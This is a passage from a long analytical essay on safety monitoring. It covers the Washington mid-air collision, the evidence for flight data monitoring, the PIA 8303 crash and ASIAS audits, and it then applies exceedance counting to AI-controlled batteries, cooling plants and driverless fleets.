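Watching for an upward trend might not have helped either. The published averages do not show whether close encounters were becoming more common. The basic layout of the helicopter routes had changed little since 1986, so the danger could have been high and steady for years. Comparing the data with a fixed standard would have been more useful, as with the missing control checks before the Bedford crash.

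Two such comparisons did not require ranking airports. A chart and the angle of the glide path were enough to show that the route left about 75 feet between a helicopter and a jet. Radar could have shown that half the flights on that section exceeded the altitude limit. There were few places to check, because the FAA published only nine helicopter charts, and only those for Washington and Los Angeles recommended altitudes below 1,000 feet.

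A rough calculation from the 85 very close encounters would also have been worrying. Suppose two aircraft collide if their centres pass within 65 feet sideways and 20 feet vertically, and suppose the distances at which they pass are spread evenly up to 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically. The chance of a collision in each encounter is then

(65 ÷ 1,500) × (20 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.0043,

or about one in 230. With 26 such encounters a year, a collision would happen about once every nine years. The real risk was probably lower, because pilots who see each other usually keep further apart. But even if this estimate were ten times too high, the danger would have been far too great for an airport with scheduled passenger flights.

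The hotspots the controllers identified are the best evidence that people could have seen the risk in advance. The group named only three places, years before the accident, and the collision happened at one of them. It is still unclear how many controllers elsewhere had given similar warnings about places where no collision followed. The FAA could not have treated every warning as a forecast, but it could have checked this one against its radar data and the geometry of the route.

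### What the investigators asked for

The NTSB made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. In one of these, it asked the agency to define a close encounter objectively and to create a public database showing where such encounters happen. Analysts could then compare airports and track changes over time without relying on each reviewer's judgment of what looked dangerous.

The number of encounters will depend heavily on how they are defined. At Washington, ASIAS's wider limits produced about 180 times as many encounters as its narrower ones. A simple distance limit is easy for outsiders to check, but it treats two aircraft moving apart the same as two on a collision course. A score like ARIA's accounts for closing speed but is harder to understand. The FAA could publish both. It should count encounters whether or not the pilots had agreed to maintain visual separation, since the official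 reviews missed the danger partly because close passes were allowed.

Such a database could use the FAA's own radar data, so it would not depend on airlines agreeing to share recordings. It could give only the month of each encounter, to keep people from identifying crews through public flight-tracking records.

The NTSB also wants the FAA to promptly notify everyone involved in a near collision or a resolution advisory. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been triggering advisories in airliners. The NTSB's other recommendations include that towers log when and why they combine positions, that the most serious conflict alerts have a clearer warning, and that the Transportation Department's inspector general audit how air traffic facilities manage safety and share data.

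The board asked the Army to set up flight data monitoring for its helicopters in US airspace and to find out why its pilots rarely filed reports. It also recommended a flight safety organisation with its own resources, separate from occupational health. The battalion's safety officers had been doing most of their safety work on matters other than flying.

### What has happened since

The FAA restricted helicopter flights around the airport immediately after the accident. On 14 March 2025 it removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts, three days after the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation to close that section whenever runway 33 was in use for landings. It also cut the maximum arrival rate on runway 1 in good weather from 36 aircraft an hour to 30.

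The FAA then used radar data, TCAS events and near-collision reports to examine other airports with charted helicopter routes, leaving Washington for a separate study. In January 2026 it told investigators that it had completed an in-depth analysis of Washington and made further changes to the routes there, but it did not give them the analysis before they finished their report. It had also checked all its helicopter charts and planned to finish the necessary updates by 29 October 2026.

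By January 2026 the Army had made it easier to attach hazard reports to near-miss reports, and its software sent every report to a safety officer, who had to respond. The Army had also ordered checks of its aircraft's transponders and updated its Black Hawk simulator for training around Washington. The reporting changes would help only if pilots filed reports, and none of these changes would alert the Army to helicopters flying above a route limit.

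Congress has concentrated on equipment that helps pilots see nearby traffic. Most aircraft in busy airspace must already broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B Out, but they are not required to carry ADS-B In, which receives those broadcasts and shows them to the crew. In the NTSB's simulations, a system using ADS-B In would have warned the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision and indicated where to look. The warning they received came about 40 seconds later and did not include the direction of the traffic.

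Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* that the House and Senate had passed competing safety bills, and that in July 2026 the NTSB was still urging lawmakers to reconcile them. On 17 November, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced an agreement to require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft. Funk (2026) reported in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* that Cruz expected the bill to pass before the end of the year, but that lawmakers had not yet settled the rules for military aircraft.

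## Does flight data monitoring prevent accidents?

Flight data monitoring probably prevents accidents, but the evidence is weakest on whether reducing exceedances reduces accidents. Supporters argue that monitoring saves lives because it lowers exceedance rates, and fewer exceedances mean fewer accidents. But an airline could lower its exceedance rates without preventing accidents, for example by making crews afraid of triggering an exceedance, or by reducing a kind of exceedance that seldom leads to an accident.

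### Do exceedance rates fall?

Don Carter of Southwest told Rosenkrans in 2009 that more approaches were stable, crews received fewer unnecessary terrain alerts, and they responded correctly to more of the alerts they did receive. Carter gave no figures and described no comparison group. The improvements may be connected, since crews who get fewer unnecessary alerts have more reason to trust the rest.

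To show an improvement, an airline needs an event rate from before monitoring began, but most airlines don't calculate one until they have a programme. The first few months of monitoring make a poor baseline. Crews already know that someone is reading the recordings and may be flying more carefully, which would make the programme's effect look smaller. Analysts are also still learning to remove false events, so a later fall in the rate may come partly from better software. An airline that has kept recordings from before the programme can solve both problems by applying its current rules to those recordings.

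Chance can also make a useless correction look effective. Suppose an airline flies 1,000 approaches a month to each of 40 airports, and the true rate of unstable approaches is 3 per cent at all of them. Each airport will average 30 unstable approaches a month, but the worst airport in any given month will typically have about 42. Managers warn crews about that airport, and the next month it has about 30. The warning seems to have cut unstable approaches by more than a quarter, although it did nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Managers can avoid this mistake by measuring the airport for another month or two before they act and using those months as the baseline.

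They also need to allow for other changes. Suppose an airline retrains the crews at one base, and their rate of unstable approaches falls from 3.0 to 2.4 per cent. If the rate at its other bases falls from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent over the same months, perhaps because the weather improved, the training probably accounts for only half of the fall at the first base. The comparison is fairest if the airline picks the first base at random and retrains the others later.

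The evidence is strongest where a specific correction led to a large and sudden change, such as the drop in collision warnings after the FAA angled an approach at Denver. The fall in missed control checks after the Bedford crash is weaker evidence, because publicity about the accident may have reduced them more than monitoring did. Monitoring can lower exceedance rates when it leads to a good correction, but the effect of an average programme is harder to estimate.

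### Do fewer exceedances mean fewer accidents?

Suppose 3 per cent of approaches are unstable and one landing in a million ends in an accident. A million landings then include 30,000 unstable approaches. Even if every accident follows an unstable approach, only one unstable approach in 30,000 ends in an accident.

Real accident rates lead to a similar conclusion. The airline association IATA counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025, eight of them fatal, according to its release as published by InTravelReport (2026). If 3 per cent of those flights had an unstable approach, about 1.16 million did. At most one in 23,000 of those approaches could have ended in an accident, and at most one in 145,000 in a fatal one. The true risk was lower, because IATA's total includes accidents in other phases of flight.

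A pilot who continues an unstable approach will therefore almost always land safely, and could continue them for a whole career without an accident. Unstable approaches may still matter, depending on what share of landing accidents follow one. If all of them did, an airline that eliminated unstable approaches might eliminate landing accidents too. If only 3 per cent did, unstable approaches would be no more dangerous than other approaches, and eliminating them would not reduce accidents.

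The two published estimates, that 16 and 66 per cent of approach and landing accidents involve unstable approaches, lie between these extremes. If 4 per cent of approaches are unstable and airlines halve that share, approach and landing accidents would fall by about 6 per cent under the lower estimate and about 32 per cent under the higher one. Both results assume that all the extra risk in unstable approaches comes from the instability and none from the weather.

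The disagreement about minor events is much older than flight data monitoring. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers later drew these numbers as a pyramid, and many concluded that reducing the small events at the bottom would reduce the disasters at the top. Critics reply that small and large accidents often have different causes, so a factory could prevent every cut finger without making an explosion less likely.

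Some evidence from airlines supports the critics. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Alexander Wang compared major US airlines in 2000 and found that those with more non-fatal incidents did not have a higher risk of passenger deaths; if anything, their risk was slightly lower. But fatal accidents were so rare that the comparison could easily have missed a real connection, and a careful airline may record more incidents because it looks harder for them. The result is a good reason not to rank airlines by raw incident counts, but a much weaker reason to ignore an event known to come early in a particular kind of accident.

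Heinrich's pyramid is most useful when the minor event and the accident are part of the same sequence. An aircraft that lands too fast and too far along the runway has already gone through most of the steps of an overrun, and on a shorter or wetter runway it could run off the end. A firm landing well within the aircraft's structural limits is not a step toward a mid-air collision, so an airline could halve its firm landings without changing its collision risk.

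A large fall in the exceedance rate may also bring only a small gain in safety, because a few severe events can account for most of the risk. Suppose that 1,000 of the 30,000 unstable approaches are severe and account for 90 per cent of the accident risk from unstable approaches, while the other 29,000 account for 10 per cent. An airline that eliminates 10,000 of the mild ones cuts its rate from 3 to 2 per cent but removes only about 3 per cent of that risk. If it instead eliminates half of the severe ones, its rate falls only to 2.95 per cent, but it removes 45 per cent of the risk.

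### Could a comparison of accident rates settle the question?

Researchers could in principle compare the accident rates of airlines with and without monitoring instead of studying exceedances, but accidents are so rare that the comparison would require very many flights. Suppose the rate without monitoring is 1.32 accidents per million flights, the world average in 2025, and monitoring cuts it by a fifth. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, researchers would need about 270 million flights in each group, which adds up to about 14 years of the world's airline traffic. If monitoring halved the accident rate, 35 million flights in each group would be enough.

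Year-to-year changes are not much help either. IATA's accident rate fell from 1.42 per million flights in 2024 to 1.32 in 2025, but the number of accidents fell only from 54 to 51, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of ten.

Airlines with and without monitoring would also differ in other ways. Where monitoring is voluntary, the most safety-conscious airlines may have been the first to adopt it, and they might have had fewer accidents anyway. Where the law requires it for large aircraft, airlines without it tend to fly smaller ones, often into airports with shorter runways and less equipment.

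Researchers could use the international rule of 2005 for a fairer test, by checking whether accident rates fell more for aircraft just above its 27,000 kg threshold than for those just below it. But the rule changed little for the many airlines that already had programmes, and few accidents involve aircraft close to the threshold.

A more practical study would count damage from events that are more common than accidents, such as tail strikes and hard landings that need repairs. If one flight in 10,000 suffered such damage, researchers could detect a 20% reduction with about 3.5 million flights in each group. Mechanics would find much of this damage whether or not the airline had a monitoring programme, so the count would depend less on how analysts define an exceedance.

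### The 83 per cent fall in fatality risk

The best-known claim about lives saved concerns the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). According to *CAST Safety Enhancements*, a reference article, the team set out in 1997 to cut the fatality risk of US commercial aviation by 80 per cent within ten years, and later reported an 83 per cent fall.

Official sources disagree about what caused the fall. FAA (2016) attributed all of it to CAST's cooperative approach, in which airlines and the regulator openly exchange safety information. But another reference article, *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST)*, which cites an FAA fact sheet from the same year, credits the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The second explanation is more believable. For example, the FAA required airliners to carry terrain warning systems by 2005, and these directly address one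 of the deadliest kinds of accident, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground.

CAST began the year after the crashes of ValuJet flight 592 and TWA flight 800, which together killed 340 people. If the baseline included those crashes, some decline would have been likely even without new measures, just as the worst of the 40 airports would probably have had a better month even if it had received no warning.

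Pooled flight data can explain very little of the 83 per cent fall, because ASIAS began only when the ten years were almost over. Some airlines already had their own programmes, which may have contributed. But CAST's method was to analyse the causes of past accidents and look for changes that might have prevented them, as DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) describes. To the extent that CAST caused the fall, it is mainly evidence that studying accidents works.

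CAST's next goal, to halve the fatality risk again between 2010 and 2025, is a better test of ASIAS because ASIAS existed throughout that period. Even so, a measure based on deaths depends heavily on a few events. The Washington collision killed 64 people on an airliner. The same failures would have counted almost five times as much if the jet had carried 300 people. They would have added nothing to the measure if the aircraft had been a few more seconds apart.

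### A programme that analysed six of a captain's 289 flights

Comparing airlines with and without monitoring also assumes that the monitoring programmes actually operate. Pakistan International Airlines (PIA) had a programme that was barely operating. On 22 May 2020 its flight 8303, an Airbus A320 from Lahore, crashed in a residential area of Karachi, killing 97 of the 99 people on board.

The aircraft had approached Karachi much too high and too fast. About 15 nautical miles from the runway it was above 9,000 feet, where a standard approach would have put it at 3,000. Controllers cautioned the crew several times and twice told them to turn away to lose height, but the pilots replied they were comfortable and continued. They had lowered the landing gear early, and one of them, most probably the first officer, raised it again about five miles out. Neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft scraped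 along the runway on its engines, took off again, and crashed after both engines failed.

PIA's written rules should have prevented this. Below 2,000 feet, crews were not allowed to descend faster than 1,000 feet per minute without a special briefing. If an approach was not stable by 1,000 feet, they had to go around, and the airline promised not to blame them for doing so. PIA's safety manual listed flight data monitoring as a function of the safety department, and the head of safety reported directly to the chief executive.

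The Aircraft Accident Investigation Board of Pakistan found in *Accident of Pakistan International Airlines Flight PIA 8303 Airbus A320-214 Aircraft* (2023) that the airline analysed under 5 per cent of its flights and had no dedicated analyst. It had analysed six of the captain's 289 flights in the previous 12 months. Analysis after the crash showed many exceedances for high speed, steep descents, high approaches and long landings, and also terrain warnings. The captain had continued several unstable approaches and never gone around. In 2019 the airline had made him a standards inspector for the A320.

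The investigators did not compare the captain with his colleagues, so his record may be a less clear warning than it looks. At a typical rate of 3 per cent, he would have had about nine unstable approaches in 289 flights. Crews around the world continue about 97 per cent of such approaches, so a typical captain would have about a three-in-four chance of continuing all nine without ever going around. The number and severity of his exceedances may well have been exceptional, but to know that, the airline would have had to analyse its other captains' flights too.

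Six flights were far too few to reveal a habit. Even if one in ten of his approaches had been unstable, a random sample of six would have had a slightly better than even chance of including none of them. Analysing only a small share of flights is less of a problem when tracking the whole fleet. An airline with 30,000 flights a year that analysed a random 5 per cent would have 1,500 flights, enough to estimate a 3 per cent rate of unstable approaches to within about half a percentage point in most years. But the sample has to be random. If mechanics download data only from the aircraft that are easiest to reach, some routes and crews may hardly appear in it.

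The Aircraft Accident Investigation Board of Pakistan listed the ineffective programme as a contributing cause of the crash, along with the regulator's failure to get it improved. The regulator's audits had found problems with the programme that were still unresolved when the aircraft crashed. European officials had concluded in 2019 that PIA could not show it had a working safety management system. They later found that the airline had not processed any of its safety reports since December 2019.

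From July 2020, less than two months after the crash, a dedicated analyst was examining almost all of PIA's flights. The quick change suggests that the airline had lacked staff and commitment more than technology, though the pandemic had also reduced the number of flights to analyse. Nobody can know whether an earlier start would have saved flight 8303. Someone would have had to notice the captain's pattern and persuade him to change, even though he had the authority of a standards inspector.

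Programmes like this one would distort any comparison of accident rates. Suppose a working programme halves an airline's risk, but 40 per cent of the flights counted as monitored belong to airlines that analyse almost none of their data. The monitored group's risk would be only 30 per cent lower than that of airlines without a programme, so researchers would underestimate the effect of good monitoring. They should compare airlines by the share of flights they analyse and how quickly they correct the problems they find. Regulators could ask for the same figures, because PIA's programme would have looked sound from its manual and organisation chart.

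### What auditors have found in ASIAS

The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation has audited ASIAS more than once and found a milder version of the same problem. By 2013 the member airlines accounted for 95 per cent of US airline operations, but ASIAS had flight recordings for only about 41 per cent. Of its 44 members, 24 supplied recordings, 12 were preparing to, and 8 did not. One airline captured only 60 to 75 per cent of its data each month because it had too few maintenance staff to download the rest.

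MITRE considered the sample large enough to follow national trends but was more concerned about which flights were missing. ASIAS had no recordings from some types of aircraft that made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year, including small turboprops such as the Saab 340. A hazard specific to one of those types could grow without appearing in the pooled recordings, no matter how many large-jet flights they included.

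FAA inspectors could not see the results either. The DOT Office of Inspector General surveyed FAA inspectors and analysts, and 475 replied. Only 292 knew anything about ASIAS, six years after it began, and 216 of those thought access to national trends would improve their oversight. The FAA replied that it had never intended the confidential data for inspecting airlines. That may justify withholding an individual airline's recordings, but not national trends, which identify no airline. In 2009, the FAA had promised to give safety staff access to trends in 2010, but it later postponed this to December 2015.

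When the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) reported again, inspectors still had no access to national trends, and the FAA had no robust process for prioritizing requests for analysis. The FAA's 2013 plan had scheduled improvements through 2018 to help ASIAS identify risks before any incident, but by 2021 the agency did not expect to have predictive tools fully in place until 2025. The FAA accepted the auditors' three recommendations, which were to set priorities, give inspectors better data, and explain how to use the non-confidential data.

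Problems with sharing data persisted elsewhere in the FAA. After several near collisions on runways in early 2023, the inspector general examined how the agency was trying to prevent more. AIN's *FAA Progressing on Runway Safety Recommendations* (2025) reports that the audit, published in March 2025, found weaknesses in how the FAA shared data and carried out its safety initiatives. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) similarly described the Washington collision as partly a failure to turn warnings into timely fixes. In January 2026, the FAA announced a reorganisation that would create a safety oversight office and replace separate safety management systems, which had their own measures, with one for the whole agency (FAA, 2026).

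The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, are reviewing aviation hazards for Congress over ten years. Their *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation—Report 2* (2024) concluded that safety organisations must keep reviewing their metrics, data and methods of analysis. *Report 3* argues that operational data could reveal problems in the aviation workforce before traditional safety indicators do. It also recommends studying how people succeed, which exceedance counts leave out. For example, analysts could look at how crews recover from a high approach in time to land safely.

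The inspector general's audits of 2013 and 2021 examined how well the FAA was building ASIAS and sharing its results, not whether ASIAS had prevented accidents. A future audit could come closer to answering that with the metrics ASIAS already keeps on CAST's measures. Auditors could choose a measure that reached some airports earlier than others, then compare how warnings, damage and serious incidents changed in each group. If serious incidents fell first at the airports that got the measure first, that would be much stronger evidence than a national fall in deaths.

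## What would such a programme count in AI-controlled infrastructure?

An airline can calculate an exceedance rate because it records what each aircraft did, has limits to compare the recording with, and knows how many approaches it flew. The same calculation would work for a cooling plant, a battery or a car run by a learned controller, which is software that gets its control rule from data or simulated practice instead of from engineers. Choosing events that are really connected with danger is harder, especially when every site runs a copy of the same model.

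### What learned controllers run today

Cooling takes about 35 per cent of a data centre's electricity, according to *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025), so it was an early target for AI. In 2016 Google reported that following a neural network's recommendations had cut cooling energy by 40 per cent, though *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics later faulted the claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The same paper cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent in a working data centre, using a controller that had learned from past records instead of experimenting on the live plant.

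*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials in two commercial buildings, where a learned controller chose about a dozen settings at a time, including which equipment to switch on. The survey counts these trials as reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of actions. It excludes Google's cooling until a primary source shows that a learned policy chose the actions, because Google may instead have used learned predictions to guide a conventional controller.

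If a network only forecasts the temperature and an ordinary optimiser picks the settings, engineers investigating an event can check the forecast and the optimiser separately, but a learned policy combines both jobs. The same distinction applies to grid batteries, where an operator may describe its software as AI whether the learned part forecasts electricity prices or sets the charging power.

Of the systems AI controls, driverless cars are the most like an airline fleet. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

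### What driverless fleets log and publish

Waymo publishes its crash rates beside estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. The figures below cover 220.6 million driverless miles up to March 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 |

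*Waymo says it has stopped 841 injuries in 271 million autonomous miles* (Dow, 2026) reports that Waymo had reached that mileage by the end of June, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than estimated for human drivers. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller but still large advantage over roughly 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

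Dividing by miles is essential when a fleet is growing this fast. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled while its crash rate per mile fell. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found the same problem in a public database of AI incidents. The database recorded between zero and four driverless-car incidents a month while the fleets grew roughly a hundredfold, so the counts mostly reflected how much the cars drove.

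The rate also depends on which miles are counted. Hubbard found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California were driven without a passenger. An empty car can still hit a cyclist, so a rate of crashes with cyclists should include all miles. But including the empty miles in a rate of passenger injuries would make it look about half as high as it is.

As in aviation, serious crashes are too rare to give early warning. Waymo's percentages imply about three serious-injury crashes in the 220.6 million miles, compared with about 50 for human drivers over the same distance. Even if the underlying risk stayed the same, there would be about a one in 12 chance of six or more in the next 220 million miles.

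California has defined a precursor, the braking event, that would be much more frequent. The *Braking Event Reporting Template* from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles has fields for the kind of object that made the car brake, its distance, the closing speed, the speed lost and the highest braking rate over half a second. If a car starts braking 12 metres from a cyclist and is closing at 10 metres per second, it is 1.2 seconds from impact at that speed. An analyst could rank events by that margin, much as an airline grades unstable approaches.

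Companies stop routinely reporting braking events at about the time their fleets begin to grow. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company applying to deploy driverless cars must list its braking events from the previous 12 months. After that, its routine reports cover miles, crashes and immobilised vehicles, though the department can ask about particular incidents.

Some manufacturers track precursors themselves. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives the car in some conditions and can perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, when it can't continue safely. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a dedicated team works around the clock to analyse every such manoeuvre in the customer fleet.

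A good average can also leave out the conditions where problems occur. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from all state freeways after the company's robotaxis drove into an active construction closure in the San Francisco Bay Area (Walford, 2026, *No Mo' Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*). The state called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it could not have revealed a growing problem on freeways. The number of closed lanes entered per closure encountered would have measured the hazard much more directly. Waymo may well have tracked that rate internally.

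### A fleet of 1,000 batteries

Suppose a company uses identical copies of one model to control its 1,000 battery sites. Each battery can charge or discharge at up to 1 megawatt (MW), and the model chooses the power every five minutes. The cell supplier allows temperatures up to 55°C, and a protective device disconnects the battery at 60°C. The company, the limits and all the counts that follow are invented.

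The company first needs a unit of exposure. The active site-hour, an hour in which the model is in control and the battery is charging or discharging, is a better choice than the calendar hour. Calendar hours would include long periods when the battery sits idle and little can go wrong. If each battery is active for six hours a day, the fleet accumulates 180,000 active site-hours in a 30-day month.

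| Event | What counts | Events in a month | Per 10,000 active site-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near a limit | Hottest cell above 50°C, or a cell within 0.05 volts of its limit at high power, for 60 seconds | 900 | 50 |
| Protective device | A device disconnects the battery or cuts its power | 18 | 1 |
| Safety takeover | An operator overrides the model because of a fault or hazard | 54 | 3 |
| Action outside the approved range | The model proposes a power that the site's safeguards do not allow | 3,600 | 200 |

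If the model starts trading more and each battery is active for eight hours a day, the fleet might have 1,200 events near a limit in 240,000 active hours. The rate is still 50 per 10,000 active hours, so the model is controlling the batteries as well as before, but each battery has a third more events. The company should therefore also report events per site.

To detect when a battery is near its temperature limit, the programme must use the reading from the hottest cell, since an average of 35°C could hide one cell at 58°C. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a similar method for data centres, which checks each rack of computers instead of assuming a uniform temperature. A cell normally approaches its upper voltage limit at the end of a full charge, so the voltage rule applies only while the charging power is still high, just as an airline's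 descent-rate limit applies only near the ground.

A cell temperature that hovers around the 50°C limit could cross it ten times in an hour. To avoid counting ten events, the software can keep an event open until the cell has stayed below 48°C for five minutes. It should also add up the minutes spent above the limit, because three hours at 54°C are worse than one minute at 51°C.

**Protective device activations** are the closest equivalent of a terrain warning or a resolution advisory. At Washington, the collision avoidance system gave no advisories close to the ground, so their absence there was not evidence of safety. Likewise, a battery will record no activations if its temperature sensor has failed or a technician has switched off its protection for maintenance. The company needs to log when each device was working and exclude all other hours from the activation rate.

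**Operator takeover.** California used to count every time a test driver switched off a car's automated system. Companies objected that this count included many routine events with no bearing on safety. According to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the state replaced it with a count of takeovers made in response to a system failure that affects driving. For the batteries, the software can log every takeover automatically and ask the operator to choose a reason, so that reviewers can separate planned maintenance from the rest. Reviewers would need to check a sample of the takeovers labelled routine, since the label depends on the operator's judgement.

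A fall in safety takeovers can be a sign of practical drift in the control room. If takeovers fell from 54 to 20 a month while the batteries came near their limits just as often, the operators might have got used to trusting the model.

Operator takeovers can also make the model look better than it is. Suppose operators start switching it off on the hottest afternoons, which make up 2 per cent of active hours but contain 30 per cent of the events near a limit. That leaves 630 events in 176,400 hours, so the model's rate drops from 50 to 36 events per 10,000 hours although the model hasn't changed. Analysts should count the hours when it was switched off separately and use simulation to estimate what it would have done in them.

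The programme would count **actions outside the approved range** that a controller proposes. Flight recordings have no good equivalent because they don't show what a pilot nearly did. Many learned controllers have a safety layer that corrects unsafe commands before they reach the equipment. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning* describes one for cooling plants that uses the laws of heat flow. For each proposed action, the layer solves an optimisation problem that respects the physical limits.

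In the battery fleet, the layer could choose the permitted power closest to the model's proposal. Suppose the layer predicts that on a hot afternoon the hottest cell will reach 47 + 10P degrees Celsius, where P is the power in megawatts. Keeping that cell at or below 55°C limits P to 0.8. If the model proposes 0.95 MW, the layer sends the battery a command for 0.8 MW instead.

If analysts counted only what the batteries did, they would miss a model whose proposals were getting worse. Out-of-range proposals could double from 200 to 400 per 10,000 hours while temperatures stayed the same, leaving the fleet more dependent on the safety layer. Rasmussen warned about this kind of hidden loss in systems with several defences.

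The layer can guarantee that some limits will hold, but it can only predict whether others will. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* distinguishes constraints on actions from constraints on future sensor readings in the building trials. Software can always block a command to send more than 1 MW, but it can't guarantee a temperature an hour ahead if the cooling fan might fail. The company therefore needs to count both out-of-range proposals and hot cells.

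### What analysts need to explain an event

An analyst can use an exceedance to decide where to look. To find the cause, the analyst needs the company to have saved the model's inputs, its proposed actions and a record of what the battery did.

| Record | What it lets analysts check |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the model or the conditions changed |
| Inputs as the model received them, with the time of each reading | Whether readings were wrong, missing or out of date |
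| Proposed action | What the model would have done without safeguards |
| Action sent, and the rule that altered it | Whether the safety layer stepped in, and why |
| Power delivered, temperatures and voltages | Whether the equipment obeyed |
| State of the protective devices | Whether they could have acted |
| Operators' commands and reasons | What people changed |

Suppose a cell reaches 53°C at 4:10 pm, after the model proposed 0.9 MW. If the saved inputs show a temperature reading stuck at 38°C since 1 pm, the company should fix the sensor link. If the readings were correct but the weather forecast was eight degrees too low, it should examine the forecast. If every input was accurate, high electricity prices may have led the model to propose that power despite the heat, and the company should reconsider the model's training objective. A recording of only temperature and power would look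 the same in all three cases.

California's rules for driverless cars require a similar record on a smaller scale. A separate recorder must store the sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep that data for three years. The DMV can also ask for the braking and steering commands the system issued and, when it investigates an incident, the software version. The braking form has no field for the commands or the version, so an analyst with only those forms could not tell whether hard braking had increased after an update.

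Thirty seconds of data would be too little for a battery, which can take hours to overheat. But the company could store all of its data. If each site saved 200 values a second at four bytes each, the fleet would produce about 69 gigabytes a day, or 25 terabytes a year before compression. Some airlines have lost a large share of their data because mechanics had no time to download it from the aircraft. A battery site with a permanent network connection avoids most of that problem.

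Analysts can ask a model why it acted as it did, but they can't be sure the answer is true. They can, however, put the model back in the same situation, which is impossible with a pilot. If they rerun it with the correct forecast and its proposal drops from 0.9 to 0.5 MW, the forecast error caused the difference. For this to work, the company has to keep every old version of the model in working order and save any random numbers the model used.

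### When 1,000 sites count as ten

Data from many sites running identical controllers contain much less information than the number of sites suggests, because the controllers will tend to make the same mistake at the same time when their inputs are similar. Pilots share training, procedures and weather, but they still differ from one another, so many of their mistakes average out over thousands of flights.

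Suppose the readings from n sites all have the same variance, s², and every pair of sites has a correlation of r. The variance of their average is

(s² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

The average of m independent sites would have a variance of s² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sites:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

For 1,000 sites and a correlation r of 0.1, m is 1,000 ÷ 100.9, or about ten. Adding more sites hardly raises m, because it can never exceed 1 ÷ r, which is ten here.

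| Correlation between sites | Effective number, 1,000 sites | Effective number, 10,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between sites means that a fleet's events are spread very unevenly across days. Suppose that on one day in four, 120 of the 1,000 sites have a cell that gets too hot, and on the other three days none do. On average, 3 per cent of sites have an event each day, and the correlation between sites is about 0.09.

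Suppose the company wants to detect a rise from 3 to 3.3 per cent. If sites were independent, the rise would stand out by about three standard deviations after one month of data. With a correlation of 0.1 between sites, reaching the same level would take about eight years, even if each day were independent of the last. The daily count would also have a standard deviation of about 54 sites instead of 5, so an analyst who used the formula for independent events would constantly raise false alarms.

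The company can recover much of the lost information by adjusting for the shared causes. If most of the correlation comes from hot weather, analysts can compare each site with others at the same outdoor temperature, or with its own record on similar days. Cutting the correlation from 0.1 to 0.01 would reduce the eight years to about eleven months. The company can measure the correlation from its own logs, and should measure it separately for each kind of event, because a worn fan affects one site while a bad price forecast affects them all.

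The formula also applies only to estimating an average. Unusual conditions, such as a combination of frost, a full battery and a faulty sensor, still occur more often across a thousand sites than across ten. If the model handles that combination badly, the problem will probably show up sooner in the larger fleet, and a single well-understood event can justify a correction at every site.

Averages also hide the worst consequence of identical controllers, which is that they can all disconnect their batteries at once. The monthly count is 1,000 whether the 1,000 batteries each disconnect once, spread across the month, or all disconnect in the same minute. The first would barely affect the grid, but if the batteries were discharging at full power, the second would suddenly remove 1,000 MW, about the output of a large power station. The company therefore also needs to define a fleet-level event,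 such as more than 20 sites disconnecting within five minutes.

Running two different models would limit the damage a flaw in one of them could do. But two models trained on the same data, or fed by the same weather service, may still fail together. The company would have to check how often they propose the same bad action in the same situation before treating the second model as an independent safeguard.

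### A new crew at every site overnight

Practical drift is usually slow because people pick up shortcuts from one another, but a software update can change every site in the fleet at once. Waiting about eight periods before relying on a trend, as the UK CAA advises, would leave a bad update in service for too long.

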